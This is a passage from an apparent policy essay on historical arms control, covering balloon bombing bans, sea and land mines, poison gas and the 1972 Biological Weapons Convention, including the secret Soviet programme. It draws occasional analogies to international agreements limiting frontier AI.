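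Royse concludes that air strength decided the votes. Most small states supported the ban because they feared the expense of another arms race. So did Britain, whose powerful navy could do nothing about an enemy passing overhead. Argentina, Montenegro and Persia voted against renewal, though none of them was an air power. The French delegate d'Estournelles de Constant argued that aircraft would help small countries defend themselves, since they could not afford battleships.

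Germany offered to sign if all the other great powers did, in effect claiming to be in a coordination game. The German jurist Christian Meurer called the offer a polite refusal. Because France was already opposed, Germany never had to show whether the offer was sincere.

Louis Renault, who spoke for France, argued that if an army could lawfully destroy an arsenal with cannon, it could also do so from a balloon, and he would not give up the benefit of new discoveries. Italy proposed a compromise that would have allowed bombing only from balloons that could be steered and that carried a military crew. A sub-committee approved this by 21 votes to 8, although the German delegate objected that steering a balloon and dropping projectiles from it were separate matters.

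The final texts omitted Italy's test. The delegates instead added four words to Article 25 of the Hague regulations on land warfare. The article already forbade armies to attack or bombard undefended towns, villages and buildings, and it now forbade them to do so "by any means whatsoever". This rule restricted targets but not weapons, which suited the countries with airships. It also assumed some control over the weapon, since nobody can steer a drifting balloon away from a village. But the delegates did not define "undefended", and the article gave no protection to defended towns. Royse observes that London had been safe from bombardment until the First World War because no gun on the Continent could reach it. German aircraft could reach the city, and they bombed it during the war.

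### A ban that never expired

The third peace conference never met, first because of the war and then because nobody revived it, so the 1907 ban has no end date. A time limit might also be useful in an AI agreement, but this one depended on an event that the parties could fail to hold.

The declaration's ban did not apply in the Second World War because the Axis powers, France and the Soviet Union were not parties to it. The US War Department nevertheless made this explicit in May 1942, stating in Circular 136 that the declaration "is not binding and will not be observed". Two years earlier, the army's manual had described the ban as being of slight value, partly because Article 25 had largely the same effect and partly because Britain and the United States were the only great powers to have ratified the declaration.

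Crozier had reasoned that nobody would gain by using a balloon that could not be aimed, but Britain and Japan both used such balloons during the Second World War. According to the Lieber Institute, one British balloon attack in 1942 did more than $4 million of damage to German electricity supplies. Other British balloons came down in neutral Sweden and Switzerland, and one caused a train collision. Japan launched about 9,000 balloons with bombs towards North America, most of which never arrived. One killed a pregnant woman and five Sunday school pupils on a trip in Oregon, the only deaths the Japanese balloons caused. Balloons that could not be aimed still had some use, at least to governments that were fighting for survival and could tolerate harm to strangers.

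Ukraine has now made balloon bombing partly controllable. In 2025 it used balloons with explosives and satellite-positioning triggers against Russian oil refineries, and later balloons carried attack drones as far as Moscow. The wind still determines where a balloon goes, but a satellite-positioning trigger could in principle release the bomb only over the target, which the Austrian timers of 1849 could not do.

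In April 2026 Colonel Ted Richard, a US Air Force lawyer, argued in an article for the Lieber Institute that the United States should formally withdraw from the declaration. China is also a party, so the ban could apply in a war between the two countries unless a country outside the treaty joined in. Richard thinks the treaty has almost no practical value, and that leaving would free American forces to use new delivery systems without appearing to break the law. This was his own opinion, not official policy. But his reasoning follows the course Crozier expected, in which engineers improve the weapon and a government loses its reason to forgo it. That process took 127 years, mainly because aeroplanes had made balloons unnecessary for bombing.

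### Sea mines with a one-hour limit

The same conference that split over airships agreed on a rule for sea mines. The danger from mines was shared, because a loose one could sink any ship that touched it. In February 1904 the Russian minelayer *Yenisei* sank near Port Arthur after striking one of the mines it had been laying. Other mines broke from their moorings and drifted, and remained dangerous after the war. China, which had been neutral, told the conference that these mines had killed five or six hundred of its people.

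Britain asked for a complete ban on unanchored contact mines, but the delegates agreed to restrict them instead. Article 1 of the eighth Hague Convention of 1907 requires an unanchored mine to become harmless within an hour after the person who laid it ceases to control it, and an anchored mine to become harmless as soon as it breaks loose. Navies could still use mines against their enemies, but a mine that had drifted for long enough would no longer be a danger to anyone.

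The rule was weaker than it looked, because states that did not yet own such mines promised only to convert their stocks "as soon as possible", with no deadline, and Russia never signed. After its initial seven-year term, the convention continued for every party that did not leave, whereas the first balloon ban had lapsed.

Steerable airships made bombing more useful to their owners, who had every reason to develop them. A mine that switches itself off, by contrast, is safer for everyone but may be less useful to the navy that laid it, which might prefer a minefield to last. Governments therefore had to require this feature by treaty, and the treaty depended on their honesty about what was inside their mines.

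### Landmines and the self-destruction standard

Anti-personnel landmines, which explode when somebody steps on or near them, raised the question again in the 1970s. Erickson, in *Changing History?*, describes meetings in 1974 and 1976 at which some governments wanted to ban the mines as indiscriminate. Others thought a built-in mechanism to destroy the mine after a time would make a ban unnecessary. The major powers also blamed the harm on careless guerrillas and poorly trained armies. A 1980 UN convention prohibited indiscriminate use, but it had many loopholes and few members.

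In 1996 its parties amended the convention's protocol on mines and adopted exact standards. The strictest apply to anti-personnel mines that troops scatter from aircraft or fire from artillery, since nobody can record the position of each one. Every such mine needs two safeguards:

- **Self-destruction.** No more than 10 per cent of the activated mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days.
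- **Self-deactivation.** The mine must also stop working when some component, such as a battery, runs out. With both safeguards together, no more than one activated mine in 1,000 may still function after 120 days.

Under these standards, up to 1,000 mines in a field of 10,000 may remain after a month, and no more than 10 should still work after four months. Hand-laid mines must meet the same standards unless the army fences, marks and guards the area. Governments could also delay compliance for up to nine years.

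The safeguards limit how long a mine is dangerous, but while its battery works, it reacts to a child just as it does to a soldier. They also leave some danger to the side that laid it. American forces used self-destructing mines in the 1991 Gulf War, but the General Accounting Office, Congress's audit agency, reported in 2002 that some commanders had been reluctant to use them, partly because they feared killing their own troops and slowing their own advance.

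### Why Ottawa made no exception

Many campaigners considered the 1996 standards a failure. Canada invited governments that favoured a complete ban to negotiate outside the usual UN forums, where objectors could have blocked a ban. The resulting Ottawa treaty of 1997 prohibits states from using, making, stockpiling or trading anti-personnel mines of any design. The United States asked for several exceptions, including one for self-destructing anti-personnel mines that it packed together with anti-tank mines. Erickson reports that the organisers refused to make concessions because they did not want to weaken the text. In December 1997, 122 states signed the treaty without the United States.

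Technology that offered control did not prevent this ban, even though it had been at the centre of the debate for two decades. Campaigners had collected evidence that mines harmed civilians long after wars ended. They also recruited retired officers who said that the weapon was unreliable and had little military value, which, if true, meant that nobody needed a safer mine. Most armies gave up little by accepting the ban, as with the balloon ban in 1899, but moral objection mattered far more this time.

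The United States continued to treat control as an alternative to the ban. In 2004 President George W. Bush declined to join the treaty but promised to give up all landmines without self-destruct features after 2010. In 2014 Barack Obama went further, barring American forces from using any anti-personnel mines outside the Korean peninsula. In 2020 the Trump administration allowed commanders to use self-destructing mines anywhere, arguing that they were safer for civilians and that forces without them would be disadvantaged against major rivals. Joe Biden restored the Korean limit in 2022, then agreed in 2024 to give Ukraine mines that stop working when their batteries run down. In December 2025 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered the geographical limit lifted again.

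The mines changed little during these reversals, while the presidents differed in how strongly they expected a war with a major power. Each government could argue for keeping the mines because they could be controlled, but that does not explain why one administration was convinced and the next was not.

### The European withdrawals

In March 2025 the defence ministers of Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania jointly recommended leaving the Ottawa treaty. Finland announced the same intention two weeks later. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) reports that all five have now left, with Poland's withdrawal taking effect last, on 20 February 2026. CTV News's *Landmine ban treaty facing ‘greatest test’* (2026) reports that the treaty's monitors called this its greatest test.

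The four ministers cited the threat from Russia and Belarus. They said that security in the region had deteriorated badly since their countries joined the treaty, and that their armed forces needed more freedom in how they defended NATO's eastern border. They promised to keep protecting civilians in wartime, and Finland's prime minister, Petteri Orpo, said his country would use mines responsibly. These assurances were about how they would use the weapon, and none of the five governments based its case on a claim that engineers had made mines safe.

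The timing is also evidence against better control as the cause. Self-destructing mines were already available when these countries joined the treaty. Finland joined as late as 2012 and destroyed about a million mines, even though Russia, its most likely enemy, had never accepted the ban. Finland reversed that decision after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

A country that expects an invasion lays mines on its own soil, where its farmers and soldiers will later have to walk. Global Rift reports that mines and unexploded ammunition may contaminate almost a quarter of Ukraine. The five governments could see that harm in a neighboring country, but they left anyway because they feared invasion more. A danger to oneself can thus stop acting as a restraint even when nobody has brought it under control. Similarly, in Tan's model of an AI race, a rise in the expected cost of waiting can lead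 a state to deploy a system that it still considers dangerous.

Mine casualties were already rising before these withdrawals. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that mines killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the highest number since 2020, and attributes this partly to new use, production and acquisition of mines. The five European countries can have contributed little to that total, since the first withdrawals took effect only in the last days of the year.

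Ukraine could not leave in the same way. Under Article 20 of the treaty, a state that is at war when its six months' notice runs out must remain a party until the war ends. Ukraine instead announced that it had "suspended" the treaty during the war, which Canada, the UN and legal experts say it has no right to do. The clause was meant for this situation, but it did not restrain a government that believed its survival was at stake.

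Ukraine and the five countries that left still belong to the amended protocol of 1996, as does Russia. Any anti-personnel mines they scatter from aircraft or artillery must therefore self-destruct on schedule.

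## Poison gas: from wind-blown clouds to agents safer for the user

Mines and balloons mostly harmed bystanders, but poison gas threatened the soldiers who released it. On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German troops released 168 tons of chlorine towards French, Algerian, British and Canadian lines, according to World History Encyclopedia's *The Terrors of Poison Gas in WWI*. They released it from cylinders in their own trenches and relied on the wind alone to carry it across.

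Britain condemned the attack, then copied it five months later at Loos in northern France. The British had 5,100 cylinders holding 140 tons of chlorine, which they hoped would be enough to overwhelm the German soldiers' simple masks. The National Army Museum records that in some places the gas blew back into the British trenches. *The Battle of Loos, 1915* puts British gas casualties at 2,632, though few died.

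This did not persuade the British to give up gas, and both sides looked for better ways to deliver it. Artillery could put gas shells well behind the enemy's front line, so a change of wind was much less likely to blow a dangerous amount back. HistoryNet reports that, by some estimates, a third of all artillery munitions contained gas by the end of the war. Masks also improved, which protected attackers from their own gas but protected defenders too. Every side gained real control over the danger, but gas became less useful as it became safer, and it never decided the war. The control was also incomplete. Mustard gas, which Germany introduced in 1917, could linger on the ground for days, so the troops who had fired it could not safely advance across it.

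### The gas declaration of 1899

The Hague conference that banned balloon bombing for five years also adopted a declaration on gas, with no expiry date. Its parties agreed not to use projectiles whose sole object was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases. The United States refused to sign. Its naval delegate, Alfred Thayer Mahan, argued that nobody had yet put such a shell into practical use, so the delegates would be voting in ignorance. Crozier had made a similar argument about balloons.

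The great powers nevertheless held small stocks of chemical weapons in 1914. The declaration limited the use of gas shells, not their possession, so these stocks are weaker evidence that governments were willing to break the agreement if necessary than the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Poison Gas in World War I* (2013) suggests. The institute rightly points out that gas had serious military drawbacks, which also help to explain why armies made no important use of it in the first year.

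Because the declaration covered only projectiles, Germany could argue that the cylinders at Ypres did not break it. The declaration therefore banned gas shells but not cylinders, which were more dangerous to the user. When armies later switched to gas shells, they were doing what the declaration prohibited, but by then both sides were using gas and the declaration restrained nobody.

Apart from some experiments with tear gas, armies abandoned restraint while gas still depended on the wind. Reliable delivery came later and allowed them to use far more gas. This order of events counts against the view that the risk of blowback had been holding armies back.

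### The Geneva Protocol and the Second World War

After the war, news stories and injured veterans kept the effects of gas in public view. In 1925 governments agreed the Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of poisonous gases and germ weapons in war. Its preamble cites the civilised world's condemnation of gas and does not mention danger to the user. States could still make and store gas. Lamberth and Scharre note that Britain, France and the Soviet Union declared that the protocol would no longer bind them if another country broke it. For them it was in effect a promise not to use gas first. The United States and Japan signed the protocol but did not ratify it until the 1970s.

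Italy used gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s, and Japan used it in China. But the main powers hardly used it against one another on the battlefields of the Second World War, although most of them had large stocks.

Fear of retaliation is the simplest explanation. In May 1942 Winston Churchill warned in a broadcast that Britain would use gas on German cities if Germany used it against the Soviet Union. He later told his chief military assistant, Hastings Ismay, that it was "absurd to consider morality on this topic". The National Interest's *Lessons From the Deadliest Chemical War (That Never Happenned)* quotes both statements and concludes that deterrence kept British and German gas in storage. The exceptions support this view, because neither Ethiopia nor China could retaliate with gas.

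German conduct also suggests that fear mattered. German chemists had discovered nerve agents far deadlier than any Allied gas, and German factories made thousands of tons of them. But an adviser told Hitler that the Allies probably had them too, so Germany had a large advantage and did not know it. A state that believed it alone had solved alignment might have similar doubts about its rival.

Lack of preparation explains Germany's restraint better at the start of the war than at the end. Legro (2000) finds that the German army had no qualms about gas, but that many of the newest agents were not ready for use when war began. Germany was also winning without them and running short of raw materials. By 1944 it was losing and had plenty of nerve agent, so it must have had other reasons for not using gas.

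Many officers disliked gas because it complicated supply, forced their own men to fight in masks and could contaminate ground they wanted to cross. *Poison Gas* (2026), a reader's letter in American Heritage, criticises the historian Barton Bernstein for leaving such practical problems out of his account of the war. The letter-writer, who trained at a US naval school for chemical and biological warfare in 1958, recalls that an attack needed fairly clear weather and almost no wind.

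Moral stigma is harder to measure. Churchill complained that objections to gas were a matter of fashion, like the length of women's skirts, so other people evidently held them. President Franklin Roosevelt publicly condemned gas and promised not to use it first, although the Geneva Protocol did not bind the United States. The country kept that promise in the Pacific even in 1945, when Japan had little ability to retaliate against American cities. Fear of retaliation does not easily explain that restraint, though American planners also had to consider Allied forces and Chinese civilians.

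Blowback probably explains little of this restraint. It contributed to officers' dislike of gas on the battlefield, but it cannot explain why the British and German air forces, which bombed cities heavily with explosives and incendiaries, did not drop gas on them. A bomber over London or Berlin was hundreds of miles from its own side's troops, too far for a change of wind to carry the gas back to them. Fear of retaliation seems the best single explanation, with stigma and gas's poor military value making it easier to hold back.

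Deterrence created its own danger, because threatening to retaliate required keeping stocks near the front. In December 1943 German aircraft bombed the Italian port of Bari and hit an American ship that was secretly carrying mustard gas. The gas killed more than 80 Allied servicemen. The accident resulted from possessing gas rather than using it, and it was made worse because doctors did not know what they were treating. The Allies kept their stocks afterwards.

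### Safer nerve gas, followed by a ban

Later accidents had more effect. In 1968 thousands of sheep died near an American test site in Utah after a nerve agent trial, and in 1969 a leak on the Japanese island of Okinawa, then under American rule, made more than 20 people ill. The United States stopped producing chemical weapons that year.

Binary munitions were meant to make storage accidents much less dangerous. Each weapon keeps two less toxic chemicals apart until it is fired, when they combine to form a nerve agent. Ronald Reagan's administration wanted them as a safer replacement for an ageing stockpile and as a counter to Soviet gas. The Senate tied twice over the money in 1983, and Vice-President George Bush broke both ties in favour. Congress did not approve the money until 1985, and production began in December 1987.

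States went on to ban chemical weapons even after safer designs were available, so safer weapons do not always undermine restraint. The same George Bush had presented an American draft of a worldwide ban in Geneva in 1984. As president he agreed with Mikhail Gorbachev in 1990 to stop production, and in 1991 he gave up the right to retaliate with gas. The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993 and came into force in 1997. It bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons, and requires states to destroy what they have. Its definition of a chemical weapon includes the components of binary systems, so the ban covers the safer designs too.

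The end of the Cold War had made gas less valuable to both superpowers, which had nuclear weapons and increasingly accurate conventional ones. Iraq's gas attacks on Iranian troops and Kurdish civilians in the 1980s had shown that smaller countries could use chemical weapons too. In the RAND game's terms, binary munitions reduced one part of the harm a country risked by abandoning restraint, but the temptation to abandon it was also falling.

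This counts against the simple theory that restraint ends once the danger can be controlled, though it was not a demanding test. Binary munitions mainly protected the people who stored and moved them. Once fired, they produced a nerve agent that could still drift, and an enemy could still retaliate. They also had some of the effect the theory predicts, because they helped supporters of chemical weapons end an eighteen-year halt in American production. The halt might have ended anyway, since the administration was worried about Soviet stocks, but the safer design made the vote easier to win.

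### The exception for law enforcement

The convention allows states to use toxic chemicals for peaceful purposes, which include "law enforcement including domestic riot control". Police may fire tear gas at a crowd, but an army may not use it as a method of warfare. One reason for the military ban is that soldiers under attack cannot tell at once whether a gas is mild or lethal, and may respond with something worse. The convention leaves the limits of law enforcement vague. CBW Events, which follows the parties' meetings, observed in 2019 that some of the convention's ambiguous terms "are not there by accident".

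That vagueness leaves room for incapacitating chemicals, which are meant to make people unconscious or helpless without killing them. They seem to remove both the moral objection to gas and the danger to the user. In October 2002 Chechen militants took hundreds of people hostage in a Moscow theatre. Russian security forces filled the building with an aerosol that acts on the central nervous system and then stormed it. The siege left 129 hostages dead, according to a US State Department statement in Lokmat Times' *Nations vote 85-10 for ban on developing Aerosol nerve agents*, and most of them died from the effects of the chemical. The rescuers could protect themselves from the aerosol but could not control each hostage's dose.

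In 2021 the parties to the convention voted 85 to 10 to close this part of the exception. They adopted the *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021) of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the convention. The decision states that using these chemicals as aerosols is inconsistent with law enforcement. It cites scientific advice that they "can have a very low safety margin", partly because people respond to them differently.

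That reasoning depends on technology. The text describes the understanding as based on the current state of science and includes a request that the OPCW's scientific advisers keep reviewing the subject. The discovery of a much safer chemical could therefore weaken the argument for the rule. But the rule has no relaxation condition that would loosen it automatically when the science changes. The parties would have to decide together, and no government could relax the rule for everyone based on its own chemists' judgment.

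Russia voted against the decision. Its envoy, Alexander Shulgin, complained that it contradicted the convention and did not name the chemicals it covered, according to TASS, the Russian state news agency. He said about 10,000 such substances existed, many useful in farming and medicine. The decision leaves other permitted uses alone, which answers part of his complaint. Law in Action's *Treating People Like Roaches* warns that the ten opponents may not feel bound by the decision. The American statement expressed concern that some countries were using the exception to hide work on weapons.

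### Tear gas in Ukraine

Drones have since let armies deliver small amounts of gas very precisely. The evidence on their use in Ukraine comes from bodies with different powers and interests. *U.S. Accuses Russia of Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine* (Rozei, 2024) reports that in May 2024 the United States accused Russia of using tear gas and chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War, probably to drive Ukrainians out of fortified positions. Days later the OPCW called the accusations that both sides had sent it "insufficiently substantiated", according to the Kyiv Independent's *Both Russian and Ukrainian chemical weapons claims insufficiently substantiated*.

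Laboratory evidence followed in November 2024, when the OPCW (2024) confirmed CS, a common police tear gas, in a grenade and soil from a Ukrainian trench. A second set of samples gave the same result in February 2025. The OPCW's *Report of the Technical Assistance Visit* (2025) describes a third investigation, into a drone that Ukrainian border guards shot at as it approached their dugout near the village of Mariivka. Two laboratories independently found CS or related chemicals in the grenades beside the wreck. None of these results established who had sent the chemicals.

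In July 2025 Dutch and German intelligence agencies went further and said they could confirm that Russia had used chloropicrin, according to the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Russia further intensifies its use of chemical weapons in Ukraine* (2025). They said drones drop a choking agent to force soldiers into the open, where Russian troops can shoot them.

In November 2026 Ukraine published its own investigation, which Meduza's *Ukrainian investigation finds Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops, AP reports* (2026) calls the first to link CS in Ukraine to the Russian military. The investigation concerned a grenade that a drone dropped on a border post in September 2024, and it relied partly on a video from a pro-Russian Telegram channel. The OPCW judged that Ukraine's handling of the evidence met its standards but did not itself name a culprit. Meanwhile in Ukraine's *Ukraine Has Evidence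 of Russian Tear Gas Attacks. What Happens Next?* (2026) reports that Ukrainian prosecutors have separately named a Russian colonel, Petr Popov, as a suspect. They allege that troops acting on his orders dropped at least seven chemical grenades on border-guard positions between September 2024 and January 2025, but no court has tried him.

Russia denies the charge. Its envoy dismissed the report, saying it relied on a fabricated Telegram post, according to *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack* (Vivdych, 2026). Russia also accuses Ukraine of using chemical weapons, and in July 2025 it asked the OPCW for a technical visit of its own. The two sides were still discussing the terms in March 2026, when the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) said the organisation has no standing mandate to identify perpetrators outside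 Syria. On 25 November, officials from 34 countries and the European Union called for an end to the use of riot-control agents in the war and for the OPCW to identify those responsible through its mechanisms, according to *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use* (Dunya News, 2026).

Ukraine counts more than 14,000 Russian gas attacks since 2022, about 3,000 of which left soldiers needing medical attention. The OPCW has tested samples from only a handful of incidents. Ukrainian diplomats say in the *Statement by the Delegation of Ukraine* (Permanent Representation of Ukraine to the OPCW, 2026) that such attacks were not widespread in 2022. They attribute the growth to Russia's failure to win quickly and to a new gas grenade that Russian forces received at the end of 2023.

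If that account is right, technology made the attacks easier, but military frustration motivated them. A drone operator far from the target is in almost no danger from gas blown back by the wind, and tear gas carries less stigma than nerve agent. The attacks have mostly used the mildest chemicals that the convention bans in war, and none of the findings described here involves nerve agents. Russia also remains a party to the convention and denies using gas, although it could have left or argued that using tear gas in battle is lawful.

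## Biological weapons: a ban on weapons thought too unpredictable to use

Poison gas mostly endangers people near where an army releases it. A contagious disease can travel much further and reach the attacker's own population, so germ weapons come closer to being a danger both sides share. The United States cited that danger when it gave up biological weapons in 1969, and within three years governments had agreed on a worldwide ban. By the time the Soviet Union signed it, Soviet leaders had approved a huge secret expansion of their programme.

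### Nixon's decision of 1969

The United States began working on biological weapons in 1942, amid fears that Germany would use them first. The work continued after the war, and by the late 1960s the army had a stockpile of bacteria, viruses and toxins (poisons produced by living things). Soon after Richard Nixon became president in 1969, his National Security Council began a six-month review of chemical and biological weapons that involved every relevant agency. The review concluded that biological weapons gave the United States no compelling military advantage.

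Nixon (1969) presented the result on 25 November in *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs*. He recalled that the subject had been almost taboo when he sat on the council in the 1950s, and said that "what we don't know usually causes more fear than what we do know". He said biological warfare had "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and might cause global epidemics. The United States would therefore give up all biological weapons, including those that only incapacitate, and confine its research to defence. Nixon added toxins to the ban in February 1970, and the army destroyed its stocks over the next few years.

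Nixon renounced biological weapons without first asking the Soviet Union to do the same. Fear of blowback could explain that, but so could a belief that the weapons were useless. His treatment of chemical weapons suggests that usefulness mattered, because he promised only not to use those first and kept the stocks.

### Were the weapons really uncontrollable?

Jonathan Tucker, an arms control scholar, calls Nixon's stated reasons for ending the American programme "demonstrably false" in *Biological warfare* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2000), a review of Ed Regis's history of the programme. Large field trials had shown that the weapons behaved fairly predictably in many conditions. None of the germs in the American stockpile passed from person to person, so they could not have started a global epidemic. In Tucker's view, Nixon ended the programme just as 25 years of work had produced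 usable weapons.

"Demonstrably false" is a little too strong. Nixon was speaking of biological warfare in general, which would include any contagious germs an enemy chose to use, and a field trial cannot show how an epidemic would develop in wartime. But Tucker's evidence undermines the usual account, in which the United States gave up weapons it could neither predict nor use. The weapons it actually owned were much less dangerous to the United States itself than Nixon implied.

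Tucker finds other motives more convincing. American planners feared that poorer countries would acquire germs as a "poor man's atomic bomb" to offset the American nuclear arsenal. Nixon could discourage them by declaring the weapons worthless, although the trials had suggested that they were effective. The Vietnam War probably mattered too. Critics at home and abroad were attacking the United States for using herbicides and tear gas there. Giving up germs may have deflected some of that criticism while leaving Nixon free to modernise the chemical arsenal, which the Pentagon valued more. Regis also points to the sheep that died near the Utah test site in 1968, but Tucker objects that nerve gas killed them.

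These motives would have responded differently if engineers had made germ weapons reliable and safe for the attacker.

| Motive for renunciation | Effect of a reliable weapon that spares its user |
|---|---|
| **Fear of uncontrollable epidemics** | Disappears |
| **Low military value** | Weakens, since commanders could plan around the weapon |
| **Keeping a cheap weapon from poorer states** | Grows, since the weapon would be worth more to them |
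| **Deflecting criticism over Vietnam** | Stays much the same |
| **Moral revulsion** | Stays much the same |

A country with a large nuclear arsenal would therefore have had more reason than before to want others to abstain, even as its own reasons to abstain weakened.

Regis and Tucker also disagree about why countries have so rarely used germs in war. Regis rejects the explanation that attackers feared the disease would spread back to their own people, because bombers and long-range missiles can strike far from home. The same objection applies to gas in the Second World War. He thinks armies found germs to be poor weapons because they work silently and slowly, while commanders want a visible show of force. Tucker replies that an invisible weapon may frighten an enemy more, and that moral revulsion against poison and disease has played a key part in the restraint. He can point to attempts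 to outlaw toxic weapons since the Middle Ages, though armies broke the taboo on gas in 1915, within months of going to war.

### A convention without inspections

Diplomats had always negotiated about chemical and biological weapons together until Britain proposed a separate ban on biological ones. The Soviet Union opposed this at first but changed its position in 1971. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, writes that the United States and the Soviet Union then settled the final wording between them, removing on-site verification and a ban on research from the British draft. It is doubtful that the draft offered much verification, since Britain had said in 1968 that verifying such a ban was not technically possible.

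The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and came into force in March 1975. Its parties may not develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or transfer biological weapons. The convention has no expiry date. A party may withdraw, but the convention contains no condition that would end the ban for everyone. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, found no such condition in any of the arms control and environmental treaties he surveyed.

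The Americans could accept a treaty without inspections because they thought they had little to lose. They had already given up their own biological weapons and did not expect anyone who kept some to gain a great advantage, and their nuclear weapons would still deter an attack. Inspection would also have been difficult. Making vaccines takes much of the same knowledge and equipment as making weapons, and the convention allows research, so a party could give an innocent explanation for much of what inspectors found.

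This was a reasonable bargain as long as germ weapons seemed nearly worthless. If one party came to value them, it could start building them with little fear of discovery. In the repeated version of the RAND game, a country that cheats gets a head start of only one round, because its rival notices and responds, but under the convention the head start could last as long as the secret did. The ban also made a secret weapon more valuable in one respect, since countries that trusted the ban had less reason to prepare defences.

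### How Soviet scientists sold genetic engineering

Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas published the fullest history of the Soviet programme in 2012. It draws on interviews with Soviet scientists and managers, papers from the Communist Party's Central Committee, and declassified British and American documents, according to CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland. The military files on the original decision are still secret, and the scientists who talked were not cleared to know how the leadership reached it. The account of motives below is therefore partly reconstruction.

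The Soviet programme began in 1928 and was stagnating by the late 1960s. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) reports that Igor Domaradskij, one of the programme's scientists, claimed the military command considered closing it. Most senior officers thought nuclear weapons had made biological weapons unnecessary. Soviet biology was also far behind, because Stalin and Khrushchev had suppressed genetics at the urging of the agronomist Trofim Lysenko. Soviet generals were thus close to the conclusion that Nixon's review had reached.

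Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist in the Academy of Sciences, helped to change their minds. He probably learned about genetic engineering from his contacts in the West. He seems to have concluded that the government would pay for the new biology only if he presented it as a source of weapons. According to the defector Vladimir Pasechnik, he wrote to the Central Committee in 1970 or early 1971 that the new techniques were vital to national defence. He reportedly modelled his memorandum on one that a physicist had sent Stalin in 1938 about nuclear weapons. Pasechnik never read Ovchinnikov's memorandum and knew of it only from friends.

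Former colleagues also recalled Ovchinnikov saying that nobody in the Central Committee would give money for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Zilinskas acknowledges that the remark may be apocryphal. Several of the scientists he interviewed thought Ovchinnikov had no personal interest in weapons and saw them as a way to gain political power and money for the researchers he favoured.

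He needed an ally in the army and found one in General Yefim Smirnov, a medical man who had directed the programme since 1954 and whose colleagues wanted to close it. The ruling Politburo left most military questions to the General Staff. Leonid Brezhnev, the Politburo's leader, disliked such questions so much that, according to one senior officer, he trembled when an exercise required him to decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Once Brezhnev had made it known that he favoured modern biotechnology, lower officials were unlikely to object.

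Zilinskas dates the decision to some point between 1969 and 1971. Leitenberg puts the Central Committee's approval of a "massive expansion" at the very end of 1971, a little over three months before the signing. Soviet leaders were therefore already preparing to break the ban when they signed it, rather than joining in good faith and leaving after a breakthrough. They carried out most of the expansion after signing. The programme eventually included 40 to 50 institutions, many of them under the supposedly civilian organisation Biopreparat, and at least seven standby factories that could begin production if a major war seemed near.

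Genetic engineering promised weapons better suited to military use than anything in nature, which challenged the belief that germs were useless as weapons. It is much less clear whether it also promised to protect the user. Zilinskas lists six factors behind the Soviet decision to pursue such weapons, including the army's habit of copying Western technology, the military balance with the United States and China, and a good chance of keeping the programme secret. The list does not include a belief that the weapons had become safer to own.

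The Soviet programme had continued after each of several earlier accidents that infected its own people. In 1937 a researcher unknowingly infected himself with plague, travelled to Moscow and infected two others, and all three died. The government moved his institute to an island. In the early 1970s smallpox virus escaped from an open-air test and reached a passing research ship, and an infected scientist carried it home, where several people died. Anthrax broke out in the city of Sverdlovsk in 1979. According to the Jamestown Foundation, President Boris Yeltsin later admitted that an accident at a military laboratory had caused the outbreak.

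The danger of blowback may have influenced Soviet plans for using the weapons. Many of the scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed thought China was the intended target, and Zilinskas reasons that a contagious germ would have been a poor choice there because it could easily have spread to neighbouring countries. Leitenberg adds that Soviet delivery systems could not reach the continental United States apart from Alaska, which left Europe and China as targets, both on the same landmass as the Soviet Union. Planners could respond to the danger without giving up biological weapons by choosing germs that did not spread between people, as the Americans had done.

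### What Moscow believed about the Americans

Soviet officials also told one another that the United States was cheating. Every former weapons scientist whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed had attended briefings where the secret police said this. The Americans had destroyed their weapons in front of the press, and in August 1972 they showed the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, a former weapons laboratory that they were converting for cancer research. Petrovsky complained that his visit had been superficial. A government that doubted the destruction could always suppose that the work had moved to a university or a private company.

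American intelligence had encouraged such doubts. Since 1965 the FBI and the US Army had been feeding the Soviet Union false information about American chemical and biological research. After Nixon's announcement they used a double agent to suggest that a secret weapons programme was continuing, and they did not tell other parts of the government. The White House and the CIA learned of the deception in early 1971, and it stopped by the middle of that year.

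How much harm this did is uncertain. According to Bangor Daily News' *Book details soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012), the 2012 history suggests that the false stories may have led the Soviet Union to expand its work on anthrax. Two years later Leitenberg concluded that the stories had not affected the decision to violate the convention. His interviews with former officials and programme managers support that conclusion better than the Central Committee papers he used. Those papers never mention the American deception, but they date from 1986 to 1992 and could easily omit an argument from 1971.

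Zilinskas thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence must have known that the American programme had ended. But military intelligence routinely exaggerated American strength to help the armed forces get money, and officers who lacked the raw reports could not easily dispute its claims. Many scientists and soldiers therefore probably believed sincerely that the United States was cheating, which was convenient for their superiors. The hope of better weapons seems to have started the expansion, since Ovchinnikov and Smirnov had both wanted something like it for their own reasons. The supposed American threat then made it hard for anyone to refuse them.

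Open inspections might have weakened that second argument by giving sceptical generals some evidence that the Americans had really stopped. But people determined to get a programme funded could probably have found another threat to justify it.

### Discovery and Yeltsin's admission

Pasechnik defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme to British and American officials. In March 1990 the two governments formally asked Moscow to end it. Leitenberg counts up to fifteen more times that their leaders and diplomats raised the matter between May 1990 and July 1991. Mikhail Gorbachev denied that the programme existed, though Politburo papers show that he knew about it. Since 1986 the Soviet leadership had been discussing a plan to destroy the stockpile and keep the rest of the programme.

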